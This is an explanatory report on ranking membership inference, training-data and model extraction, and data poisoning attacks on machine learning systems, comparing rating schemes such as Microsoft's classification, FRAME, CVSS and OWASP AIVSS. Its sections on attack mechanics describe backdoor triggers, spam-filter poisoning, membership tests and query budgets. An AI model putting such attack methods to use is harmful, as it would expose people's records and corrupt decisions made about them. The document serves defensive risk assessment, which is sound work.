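# Ranking membership inference, extraction and poisoning attacks on machine learning systems by harm and likelihood

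## The attacks to be ranked and what a severity rating measures

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine learning systems learn from data, and of defences against them. Researchers found the first attacks on training data in 2006 and 2008, against programs that learned to recognise computer worms and spam. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

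Most of those papers test whether a particular attack works. A team that runs a model, such as one a lender uses to decide on loan applications, has to choose which attacks to defend against first. Researchers have shown that several attacks work on similar models, and the team has money for only one or two defences.

During training, a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them has the model. After training, the owner deploys the model, and people query it by sending an input and getting an output back. The output may be a label ("decline"), a label with a confidence score ("decline, 0.93") or, from a language model, a passage of text. Attackers can act during training or once the model is in use.

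### Four attacks

The standard attack names come from the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

**Membership inference** means using a model's behaviour to tell whether a given record was in its training data. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model trained on records of loan defaults, where anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns that the neighbour defaulted. The attack works because models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than new ones. In the simplest version, the attacker feeds in a record, measures the model's error on it, and declares the record a member if the error is below a threshold. The attacker must already have the record, or a good guess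 at it, and learns only whether it was in the training data. That fact reveals a diagnosis if the dataset is a study of patients with a rare disease, but almost nothing if it is a scrape of public web pages.

**Training-data extraction** means getting a model to reveal the content of records it was trained on. The attacker doesn't need to have the record beforehand. Suppose a company trains a support chatbot on old customer emails, and a stranger types the first line of a typical complaint. If the chatbot completes it with a real customer's name and account number, the stranger has extracted training data. The attack mostly concerns generative models, which sometimes memorise examples and reproduce them word for word. Kiribuchi and colleagues list demonstrations on language models and image generators. Extraction can include membership inference as a step, in which the attacker generates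 many outputs and then uses a membership test to pick out the ones that are probably real records.

**Model extraction**, also called model stealing, means copying a model's function, or recovering its parameters, by querying it. Tramèr and colleagues first demonstrated it against several online prediction services, copying models that included decision trees and neural networks. Attackers generally cannot make an exact copy, as Vassilev and colleagues report, so they settle for a model that behaves much the same. Even guaranteeing a functional match is computationally intractable in the worst case, although attackers rarely need a guarantee. When an attacker copies a language model by training a new model on its outputs, this is usually called distillation. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. It is an attack when done without the provider's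 permission, which many providers refuse in their terms of service.

**Data poisoning** means altering or adding training data so that the model misbehaves. Of the attacks ranked here, it has the best-known public cases. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that kept learning from its conversations on Twitter, and had to take it down within 24 hours because of what users had taught it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. Somebody also submitted near-identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal malware service began to misclassify that family. All three systems kept updating on material that outsiders could supply. Vassilev and colleagues nonetheless judge poisoning hard to mount in practice, since the attacker needs some control over training.

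Some poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse overall, and some aim to cause wrong answers on a few chosen cases. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The first published backdoor attack, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

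The term "extraction" covers two attacks with different victims and defences, so a risk register entry that reads only "extraction attack" cannot be rated. Training-data extraction recovers people's records from the model, while model extraction copies the model itself and may expose no records. Differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any single record can influence the result, also limits what an attacker can learn about that record, but it offers no guarantee against someone copying the model.

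Ordinary theft, in which an intruder breaks into a server and downloads the weights without having to query the model, belongs to neither category. Microsoft (2023) leaves such cases to its general rules for software vulnerabilities.

### What each attack breaks, and who loses by it

Security engineers classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information have access to it. Integrity, for a model, means that its outputs serve its owner's intended purpose rather than an attacker's. Availability means that users can get timely and reliable service. Vassilev and colleagues, as is usual in their field, write "privacy" where a security engineer would write "confidentiality", so their taxonomy lists model extraction as a privacy compromise even when the only secret at stake is a company's weights.

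| Attack | What it breaks | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Confidentiality | The person whose record it is |
| Training-data extraction | Confidentiality | The people in the records |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality | The model's owner |
| Data poisoning | Usually integrity; sometimes availability or confidentiality | The people the model decides about, and its other users |

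Poisoning can cause more than one kind of harm. In an early attack on spam filters, attackers put long runs of ordinary words into spam messages, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack on availability because it degraded the whole service. Poisoning can also damage confidentiality. Kiribuchi and colleagues list attacks in which someone plants training records and then queries the model heavily to learn about the rest of the data.

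The last column uses the word "first" because one loss can lead to others. A copied model costs its owner money, but whoever holds the copy can also use it to find inputs that the original will misjudge (researchers call this evasion), without sending the original any suspicious queries. Anyone drawing up a ranking has to decide whether to count that later damage as part of the harm from model extraction. Leaving it out understates the attack, but including it counts the same damage twice if evasion is ranked separately.

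The model's owner pays for the defences, but only one of the four attacks, model extraction, harms mainly the owner. The defaulter whose record leaks and the applicant whom a corrupted model turns down are harmed too, and they have no say in how much is spent on defence. A ranking that counts only the owner's losses will therefore put model extraction higher than one that counts everybody's.

### Harm, likelihood and expected loss

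Harm is how bad the consequences are if the attack succeeds, and for whom. As Microsoft notes in its guidance on AI risk assessment, it depends more on how the model is used than on the attack technique. A corrupted classifier can do more harm when it reads medical scans than when it sorts holiday photographs. Harm also grows the longer an attack goes unnoticed. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) tested a method for ranking attacks on real systems. The people who ran a review-scoring model for an online shop worried more about manipulated scores than about slowdowns, because users or administrators would spot a delay and fix it.

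Likelihood is the chance that somebody tries the attack in a given period, times the chance that the attempt succeeds. Academic papers measure the chance of success, usually under laboratory conditions, but contain little evidence about whether anyone is likely to try the attack. An attack with a 95 per cent success rate in a paper may therefore have no real-world users.

A severity rating is the label or number that a scheme assigns to an attack, and schemes differ in how much likelihood affects it. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the manual for the software industry's scoring system for ordinary vulnerabilities, states that the base score measures severity, not risk. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems also takes ease of exploitation into account. So "severe" may mean "very bad if it happens" in one document and "very bad and fairly easy" in another.

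The cleanest way to keep the parts separate is to write out the expected loss:

expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted) × harm

Take invented figures for the lender, over one year:

- Membership inference: 0.40 × 0.25 × $100,000 = $10,000
- Data poisoning: 0.02 × 0.50 × $2,000,000 = $20,000

Poisoning does twenty times as much harm as membership inference, but membership inference is ten times as likely (0.10 against 0.01). Multiplying harm by likelihood puts poisoning ahead by two to one, a much smaller gap than either measure gives alone. The ranking is also fragile. If the chance of a poisoning attempt were half of one per cent instead of 2 per cent, its expected loss would drop to $5,000, below that of membership inference. Few teams could credibly say which of those two percentages is right for their own model.

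The second factor is a conditional probability, the success rate among people who would actually try the attack. They may be better equipped than the average attacker or much worse. The formula also allows for only one attempt a year. If attackers try every week and each success does new damage, the expected number of attempts replaces P(attempt).

Two objections to the formula have some force. First, because it uses an average, it rates ten losses of $200,000 the same as a single loss of $2 million, even though a lender that could absorb the smaller losses might not survive the large one. Second, the harm column puts a leaked medical fact and a wrongly refused loan on the same scale, which is a moral judgement expressed as a number. The calculation is still worth doing, because a team that ranks attacks by instinct makes the same judgements without writing them down, so nobody can check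 them.

### What the attacker can see and change

P(success if attempted) means little until someone says what the attacker has to work with. Six levels of access cover most cases:

1. **No access.** The attacker cannot query the model. They can still build a stand-in from public data, attack that, and hope the result carries over.
2. **Labels only.** Each query returns a bare decision or, from a language model, plain text. Some forms of membership inference work even here.
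3. **Confidence scores.** The output also shows how sure the model was. For a language model, the equivalent is the probability it gave to each candidate word.
4. **Weights.** The attacker has the model itself, as everyone does when a developer publishes one openly. Model extraction loses its point, since there is nothing left to copy.
5. **Ability to contribute training data.** The attacker posts reviews, sends emails or edits web pages that later end up in the training set. Some attackers at this level can also choose the labels on their examples. Others cannot, as when antivirus software labels the files they submit.
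6. **Control of the training process.** The attacker can change the training code or the model's parameters directly. A contractor or cloud service that trains the model for its owner is in this position.

Security researchers often shorten the list to three labels: "black-box" for an attacker who knows almost nothing beyond what queries return, "white-box" for one who knows everything, and "grey-box" for anyone in between. These labels lose detail. For example, Vassilev and colleagues still class an attacker who holds the weights but has never seen the training data as grey-box.

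Levels 1 to 4 describe what the attacker can see, while levels 5 and 6 describe what the attacker can change. The numbers only partly reflect increasing access, because an attacker may be able to change a lot while seeing very little, or the reverse. For example, people attacked Gmail's filter by sending email, which takes no knowledge of the weights. A useful threat description therefore states both what the attacker can see and what they can change, since a difference in either can change how the four attacks rank.

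An attack's rank can also change with the rating scheme. Microsoft rates poisoning Critical, its top rating, whenever the model makes decisions that affect other users, but the five worst attacks that Shapira and colleagues identified for the shop's review-scoring model include no poisoning.

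## Choosing a rating scheme

Five published rating schemes are specific enough to try on the lender's loan model. They rank the four attacks differently, mostly because they use different inputs. For example, Microsoft rates an attack by the sensitivity of what leaks, while a group at Ben-Gurion University gives most weight to how hard it is for an attacker to get access. Before adopting a scheme, a team needs to know which inputs most affect its ranking and whether its arithmetic works as its designers intended.

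### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft uses its classification to sort reported flaws in its AI products. An analyst finds the row for the type of attack, checks how sensitive the affected data or model is, and reads off one of four labels. Microsoft publishes no rule for how much ease of exploitation should change the rating.

| Attack | Critical | Important | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
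| Data poisoning (2023 version) | Other users are affected | – | – | Only the attacker is affected |
| Model extraction | Weights are Highly Confidential or Confidential | Weights are General | – | Weights are Public |
| Training-data extraction | – | Data are Highly Confidential or Confidential | Data are General | Data are Public |
| Membership inference | – | – | Data are Highly Confidential or Confidential | Data are General or Public |

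The poisoning row comes from the 2023 version. Microsoft has since renamed the document and added a section on harmful content. The version online in June 2026 has the same ratings for the other three attacks, but it appears to have no category for attacks that change the model itself. Microsoft still listed such a category in its bug bounty programme in December 2024. A team citing a current Microsoft rating for poisoning should check the live page.

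The sensitivity classes come from Microsoft's older classification for online services. Payment data and customer data are Highly Confidential. Unreleased source code is Confidential, a postcode not linked to a person is General, and open-source code is Public.

The lender trains its model on customers' loan records, keeps the weights secret and uses the model to make decisions about other people. Poisoning and model extraction are therefore both rated Critical, training-data extraction Important, and membership inference Moderate. If the lender published the weights, model extraction would drop to the bottom of the list, and the other three ratings would not change.

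These classes are based on harm to a business. Microsoft defines Highly Confidential data by the damage that disclosure would do to the business, its shareholders, partners or customers. A person whose medical history ends up in a scraped training set may not belong to any of these groups, so a team that holds such records would have to widen the definition.

Microsoft also rates a leak through a model below the same leak through an ordinary software fault. If a missing access check exposes one customer's sensitive data to another, the fault is rated Critical. If an attacker reconstructs the same data from a model, the rating is at most Important. Microsoft doesn't state a reason. One possible justification is that a broken access check exposes complete and accurate records, while a model may reveal only fragments, some of them wrong. That doesn't apply to a language model that repeats a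 customer's record word for word. Copying a model's weights, by contrast, is rated Critical even if they are only Confidential, which is one step above the rating for extracting customers' payment data.

Microsoft rates an attack that draws information out of a model only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", but it does not specify a figure. The rating for membership inference could therefore depend on the analyst. One might accept a test that is right 60 per cent of the time and record a Moderate flaw, while another might require near-certainty and record nothing.

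The labels also affect what Microsoft pays. Under the December 2024 rules, a Critical report could earn $30,000, an Important one $12,000 and a Moderate one nothing, so nobody could earn money by showing that membership inference worked on Copilot, the company's AI assistant. eWeek, a technology news site, later reported that Microsoft would pay up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws in Copilot, and gave membership inference as an example. Because people look for flaws that earn money, the number of reported flaws may not reflect how common an attack is.

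Microsoft's severity table has no column for how hard an attack is to detect, although Microsoft gives this elsewhere as a reason to worry about poisoning. In a supplement for the company's engineers, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) described a firm that scrapes market data from a trusted website after an intruder has tampered with it. The firm's model cannot detect that the data are bad. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* names poisoning as the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there are no standard ways to detect or stop it and developers depend on unvetted public datasets.

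### Weights from expert comparisons

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) proposes a score modelled on CVSS, the software industry's system for scoring vulnerabilities. The score has four groups of attributes: the access and knowledge an attacker needs, the damage the attack does, how complex it is to carry out, and how well it works. To weight the attributes, the researchers asked eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning to compare them two at a time on a nine-point scale. One question was whether it is harder for an attacker to get data resembling the training set or to control what the system's sensors pick up.

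The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns such answers into weights. Suppose an expert judges attribute A three times as important as B, and B twice as important as C. To be consistent, the expert must also judge A six times as important as C. The weights are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the researchers calculated a consistency ratio for each expert and asked anyone whose ratio was above 0.1 to revise their answers. They averaged the results across the experts and scored each attack by a weighted average of its attributes. Demanding requirements lowered the score.

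The experts' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.75. For eight experts, that corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.71 between any two of them. This agreement is strong, but it doesn't show that the experts are right, because all eight could share the same wrong picture of a typical attacker.

According to the experts, the deployed model file is the hardest for an attacker to access, and the training data and labels are also hard to access. Data that merely resemble the training set are easy to find. The experts considered tampering and disclosure worse than denial of service, but the attacker's requirements affected the final score more than either the damage or the success rate. Two kinds of evasion and model extraction therefore scored highest, since they need only ordinary queries. Poisoning scored low despite its impact because the attacker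 must be able to write to the training set.

Bitton and colleagues call a score weighted in this way severity, but it is closer to a measure of likelihood than of harm. A team that multiplied the score by its own likelihood estimate would count the difficulty of access twice.

Poisoning's low rank also depends on which poisoning attacks the researchers included. In all eight techniques in their catalogue, the attacker calculates the malicious samples by optimising them against the target model or a stand-in for it, and four assume perfect knowledge of the target. The BadNets patch needs no such calculation. Write access to the training data is also not always hard to get, as the attack on Gmail's filter showed. The experts' main reason for ranking poisoning low does not apply to a system that retrains on whatever its users submit.

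Respondents judged attacks far harder to carry out when the system's owner tries each new model on a small share of live traffic before a full release. A lender that does this can reasonably lower its estimate of the likelihood of poisoning that makes the model worse overall. But a backdoor would probably pass the trial, because the trigger is unlikely to appear in the sample.

### FRAME

One fixed ranking of attacks cannot suit both a filter that retrains on incoming email and a model that its owner trained once on a locked-down dataset. FRAME, a method from Shapira and colleagues, ranks attacks separately for each system and each type of attacker. The owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, what a chosen attacker could do to it, and how bad various outcomes would be. Software converts the answers to numbers between 0 and 1 and uses them to calculate the ranking.

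The calculation starts with feasibility, F, which is the product of the scores for everything the attack requires:

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

An attack that requires two things, scored 0.5 and 0.4, has a feasibility of 0.20. FRAME then takes the logarithm and rescales it, so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1:

N = (log(F + ε) − min) ÷ (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) among all the attacks, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The likelihood, L, is N times the attack's success rate in published experiments. FRAME does this separately for digital attacks, such as queries over the internet, and physical ones, such as altered road signs, and combines the two:

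L = 1 − (1 − L of the digital attack) × (1 − L of the physical attack)

The final risk score is 10 × L × I, where I stands for impact.

The printed formula for impact contains an error. Each bad outcome of an attack has a severity score, s, and the paper gives

I = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Shapira and colleagues write that I increases with the number of outcomes and their severity, but their formula makes it decrease. An attack with two outcomes scored 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, while a harmless attack gets 1. Subtracting the product from 1 corrects this, giving 0.90 for the first attack and 0 for the harmless one. They use that form to combine digital and physical likelihoods, so they probably left out the "1 −" by mistake. Their published results also fit the corrected version, since attacks on integrity scored highest for the shop's review-scoring model, whose owners thought integrity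 mattered most. A program written from the paper needs this correction, or it will rank the most harmful attacks lowest.

The rescaling of feasibility causes a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose the most feasible attack on a list has F = 0.5 and the least feasible has F = 0. An attack with F = 0.05, a tenth of the top value, gets N = 0.63 if ε is 0.001, and N = 0.82 if ε is 0.000001. Where they set out the formula, Shapira and colleagues describe ε only as small. Its size can decide the order. Suppose the attack with F = 0.5 works 70 per cent of the time, the one with F = 0.05 works 95 per cent of the time, and both do the same harm:

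| ε | Likelihood of the easier attack | Likelihood of the harder attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Without the logarithm and the rescaling, the easier attack would lead by 0.35 to about 0.05.

An attack's score also depends on which other attacks are on the list. If the least feasible attack had F = 0.01 instead of 0, the harder attack's N would drop from 0.63 to 0.40 (with ε at 0.001), even though that attack had not changed. The least feasible attack also always gets a likelihood of zero, even if it is quite feasible. A team can avoid both problems by using F directly, although F is a product of questionnaire answers and only roughly approximates a probability.

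FRAME also assigns zero risk to attacks that the system's design makes impossible. For example, if the system returns only decisions, every attack that needs confidence scores gets a zero. This is right for the common versions of membership inference, but some versions need only the predicted labels, so the team has to make sure its list includes them.

FRAME takes its success rates from papers published since 2010. If some experiments match the attack and the system exactly, it uses only those. Otherwise it uses looser matches and gives them less weight. Few experiments match the attacks ranked here. Computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of the papers, and more than 80 per cent of the recorded attacks target integrity. In language processing, 94 per cent target integrity, so attacks on privacy make up at most 6 per cent. ChatGPT extracted the records from the papers, and when the researchers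 checked 50 of them by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, including the review-scoring model, a malware filter for email, a controller for mobile-network traffic and one for satellite beams. The people who ran the systems agreed with the rankings, and three experts rated their accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. But all of them saw FRAME's rankings before judging them, and it is easy to agree with a plausible list. Having the experts rank the attacks themselves, then comparing their rankings with FRAME's, would have been a stricter test.

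The results vary sensibly from system to system. For the review-scoring model, the leading evasion attack scored 5.984. Model extraction came fifth with 2.682, and none of the other three attacks ranked in this report made the top five. For the email filter, privacy attacks ranked higher because email is sensitive and the owner had to comply with regulations. The experts suggested adding one question to the questionnaire, about how many queries an attack needs, because an owner who monitors traffic may notice an attacker who sends many.

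Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a ranking after the owner adds a defence, but their rule makes defences look better than they are. They multiply the old risk score by the attack's success rate against the defended model. The old score already includes the success rate against the undefended model, so the new score includes both rates. If a digital attack scores 6.0 and a defence cuts its success rate from 0.8 to 0.3, their rule gives 6.0 × 0.3 = 1.8, but the new score should be 6.0 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25.

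### CVSS

Many security teams already score ordinary software flaws with CVSS and would like to put attacks on models into the same queue. Version 3.1 is simple enough to work by hand. FIRST has replaced it with version 4.0, so the figures below show how this kind of score behaves and are not current ratings. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the version 3.1 formulas are:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

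impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

Suppose an attacker reaches the lender's model over the internet with an ordinary customer account. The attack is complicated, but it doesn't depend on anyone else clicking on anything. Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62. If the analyst uses that figure for every attack, only the harm differs:

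| Attack | Harm the analyst enters | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Low loss of confidentiality | 1.41 | 3.1 |
| Training-data extraction | High loss of confidentiality | 3.60 | 5.3 |
| Data poisoning | High loss of integrity | 3.60 | 5.3 |

Model extraction would also score 5.3 if the analyst treated the loss of the weights as a high loss of confidentiality.

Extraction and poisoning tie because C and I enter the formula in exactly the same way. A high loss of confidentiality always counts as much as a high loss of integrity. In effect, FIRST gives leaked records and corrupted decisions equal weight, whether the system sorts photos or screens for cancer. The formula doesn't account for the number of people harmed, and it doesn't add harms together. An attack that caused high losses of both confidentiality and integrity would score 6.8, only 1.5 points more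 than an attack that caused one of them.

CVSS 3.1 lets an organisation change the relative weights of confidentiality and integrity in an optional "environmental" score. If the lender rates integrity as highly important, the value of I rises from 0.56 to 0.84, and poisoning goes from 5.3 to 7.1 while training-data extraction stays at 5.3. Anyone who takes the base score from a public database gets equal weights without having chosen them.

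The difficulty of an attack has a modest effect on its base score. If the lender's analyst decided that poisoning was simple to carry out, its base score would rise from 5.3 to 6.5. The likelihood that anyone will try the attack does not affect the base score.

Version 4.0 changes how an analyst records harm by separating damage to the system under attack from damage to other systems, according to the manual for OWASP's own scoring system. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. If a poisoned fraud detector causes a separate payments system to release money, the analyst can enter both losses. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 have different inputs, and OWASP tells its users not to treat a 3.1 score as a 4.0 score.

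### What OWASP adds

OWASP's scoring system, AIVSS, starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act by operating other software. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the 0.8 version to 19 March 2026. OWASP's reasoning is that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act on its own. A flaw that exposes a database is worse if the agent can also read the contents and email them to a competitor. The formula therefore closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

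uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, access to tools and memory between sessions. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if the flaw is theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

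If two attacks on the same undefended agent have a factor sum of 6, public exploits, and CVSS scores of 5.0 and 3.0, their AIVSS scores are 7.9 and 7.1. The gap shrinks from 2.0 to 0.8 and both attacks fall in the High band, but their order stays the same. The formula cannot reverse the order of two attacks with the same factor sum, multiplier and defences, but a difference in the multiplier can reverse it. If the attack with the CVSS score of 5.0 were only theoretical, its AIVSS score would be 6.5, below the other attack's 7.1.

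Researchers have publicly demonstrated all four attacks ranked here, so that difference will seldom arise, and for most teams AIVSS will leave the four in their CVSS order. It will also add little for a plain classifier, where a factor sum of 1.5 raises a CVSS score of 5.0 to 5.7. AIVSS is more useful for comparing one attack across several agents with different factor sums. OWASP organises it around ten risks to agents, including tool misuse and identity impersonation. None of the ten headings mentions membership inference, either kind of extraction, or data poisoning, and the closest cover manipulated memory and the supply chain. OWASP also warns that the scores are ordinal. They rank findings without measuring the distance between them, so they should not be averaged.

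OWASP's ranked lists address the attacks more directly but give a team less to calculate with. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10 ranks input manipulation first, data poisoning second, membership inference fourth and model theft fifth. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks poisoning fourth (*LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*). A general ranking cannot reflect whether a particular lender retrains on material its customers submit, and that may be the most important factor for poisoning.

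Another way to rank attacks is by how much companies fear them. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who had worked on Microsoft's 2019 supplement, and his colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations. Asked which attack would affect them most, more organisations named poisoning than any other, and 25 of the 28 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest, because they took place before most companies had deployed a language model and recorded worries rather than incidents.

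### Checking scores against real losses

A severity score should be higher for attacks that turn out to cause greater losses. Bitton et al. and Shapira et al. relied on expert opinion instead of checking this, so a mistake shared by the experts would go undetected. OWASP describes the 0.67 floor in AIVSS as a provisional figure that its contributors agreed on, to be adjusted once organisations report how well their defences work.

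Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 threats to machine learning, 55 from research papers and 38 from two public databases of attacks and incidents. They also examined 854 software repositories. They trained a neural network on code, model files and threat reports to estimate severity, and they report validating its scores against entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and against the costs of incidents.

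That is the right kind of evidence, but it does little to settle the order of these four attacks, because CVE mostly records faults in software. The most common faults Foundjem and colleagues found in machine learning repositories were denial of service, poor checking of inputs and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A score could predict the damage from such faults very well and still rank membership inference wrongly, because that attack works on a model whose code has no faults.

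### Which scheme to use

No scheme here is good enough to adopt whole, so the lender would do better to combine parts of several, estimating harm and likelihood separately as in the expected-loss formula. Microsoft's sensitivity classes are a quick way to sort leaks by harm, once the team has extended them to people who are not its customers. FRAME's questionnaire is the best starting point for likelihood because the owner has to state what a particular attacker can do, but the team should correct the impact formula and leave out the rescaling. The team can use the weights from Bitton and colleagues to check its estimates of how hard each kind of access is to get. CVSS is worth calculating if the company's existing process requires a number, and AIVSS if the model runs inside an agent.

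A team with only an hour can use Microsoft's table, provided it treats the result as a rating of harm and separately considers whether anyone could carry out the attack. Considering this could easily break the lender's tie between extraction and poisoning, because copying the model takes a customer account and time, while poisoning it takes access to the training data.

The table below sets out the orders and the assumption that does most to produce each one.

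| Scheme | Order of the attacks | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, applied to the lender (poisoning as rated in 2023) | Poisoning and model extraction tie; then training-data extraction; then membership inference | Secret weights matter more than secret records |
| Bitton and colleagues | Model extraction near the top; poisoning low | Attackers can seldom write to the training data |
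| FRAME, by Shapira and colleagues, applied to the review-scoring model | Model extraction fifth, behind evasion and slowdown attacks; the other three outside the top five | The owner has described the attacker correctly, and laboratory success rates carry over |
| CVSS 3.1 base score, with equal exploitability | Training-data extraction, model extraction and poisoning tie; membership inference last | A high loss of confidentiality is exactly as bad as a high loss of integrity |
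| AIVSS, by OWASP | Usually the same as the CVSS 4.0 order | An agent's abilities make every flaw worse by the same rule |
| OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Poisoning second, membership inference fourth, model theft fifth | One order suits every system |
| Companies interviewed in 2020 | Poisoning first | The attack that companies fear most is the one to put first |

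## Setting the attacker's access level

If the lender posts its loan model's weights online, nobody needs to extract the model any more, but membership inference gets easier. If the lender starts retraining the model on documents that applicants upload, anyone with an account can try to poison it. Neither change affects how bad a leaked record or a wrong decision would be. A team that scores the attacks before deciding what access the attacker has will be comparing attacks by different kinds of people.

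### What each kind of access allows

The table compares the four attacks across the six levels of access. "Easier" means the attacker succeeds more often, or with less work, than with labels or plain text alone. The fifth row covers an attacker who can also query the model.

| Access | Membership inference | Training-data extraction | Model extraction | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
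| Labels or plain text | Possible | Possible for language models | Possible | Impossible |
| Confidence scores | Easier | Easier | Easier | Impossible |
| Weights | Easier | Easier | Pointless | Impossible, except in the attacker's own copy |
| Can add training data | Easier | Easier | Possible | Possible |
| Controls training | Usually pointless | Usually pointless | Pointless | Easiest |

To infer membership from labels alone, an attacker has to query many altered versions of a record and see how much change it takes to flip the label. Confidence scores show the model's error almost directly, so one query can be enough. Weights also expose the model's internal calculations, but this helps only modestly. *ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks on image classifiers with and without the weights. On the simplest network, having the weights raised the attack's accuracy by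 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The dataset itself mattered more. Without the weights, accuracy ranged from 56 per cent on pictures of clothing to 77 per cent on photographs of animals and vehicles, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

An attacker can extract training data from a language model using only its text output, but a loan classifier that returns only "decline" reveals almost nothing about the content of anyone's record. Scores let the attacker rank candidate secrets, such as possible account numbers, by the probability the model assigns them. An attacker who has the weights can run as many prompts as they like on their own computers.

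Seeing the model's scores helps an attacker extract it because a score carries more information than a label, so the attacker learns more from each query. Being able to plant training data doesn't obviously help with extraction.

An attacker who can only query a model can't poison it, because using the model doesn't change it. If the owner retrains on the queries, the attacker belongs in the fifth row. Someone who controls training can choose the examples and labels or edit the weights directly. That person can usually read the training records too, so they don't need to infer or extract anything.

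### How often outsiders have that access

The best evidence comes from Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023 they surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data, and asked each to describe one project. They found that 32.8 per cent let third parties send queries and see the outputs, while 25.1 per cent gave third parties no access. These are percentages of all respondents, including the quarter who skipped at least one of the four questions behind the figures. Among those who answered all four, about 44 per cent allowed queries and a third allowed no access.

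The researchers then counted the systems that met each attack's usual assumptions:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Share of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Queries and outputs | 37.3% |
| Model extraction | Queries and outputs, with the weights still secret | 35.3% |
| Poisoning without a trigger | Access to training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Access to training data, and queries to set off the trigger | 4.7% |

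They did not cover text extraction from language models, and turned away people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

The lender should be careful with these figures. "Third party" in the survey meant anyone at all, and the researchers grouped a company's clients with its employees, so the 37 and 35 per cent may leave out attackers with an ordinary customer account. Only 4.8 per cent of respondents, about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance. The researchers asked whether third parties could access training data, but someone who can read a dataset can't necessarily change it. They also dropped a planned question about whether systems withheld confidence scores, so the results don't distinguish the second row of the access table from the third. Respondents reported on their own systems and may not have known all the ways to access them.

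Even where outsiders can send queries, they often can't send enough. Grosse and colleagues compared the limits that respondents reported with the number of queries used in 40 papers on model extraction:

| Queries over the model's lifetime | Systems that allow this many | Papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
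| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

An attack that needs more than 100,000 queries could work on about 17 per cent of the systems, while one that needs only a few dozen might work on as many as 44 per cent. Most of the papers study attacks that need a number in between, but few real systems have limits in that range. The limits matter much less for membership inference, because most versions need only one query for each record. The lowest answer on the printed questionnaire is "fewer than 10", with no separate option for zero, so some of the systems in the first row may allow a few queries. That would be too few to copy a model but enough to check whether a neighbour is in the data.

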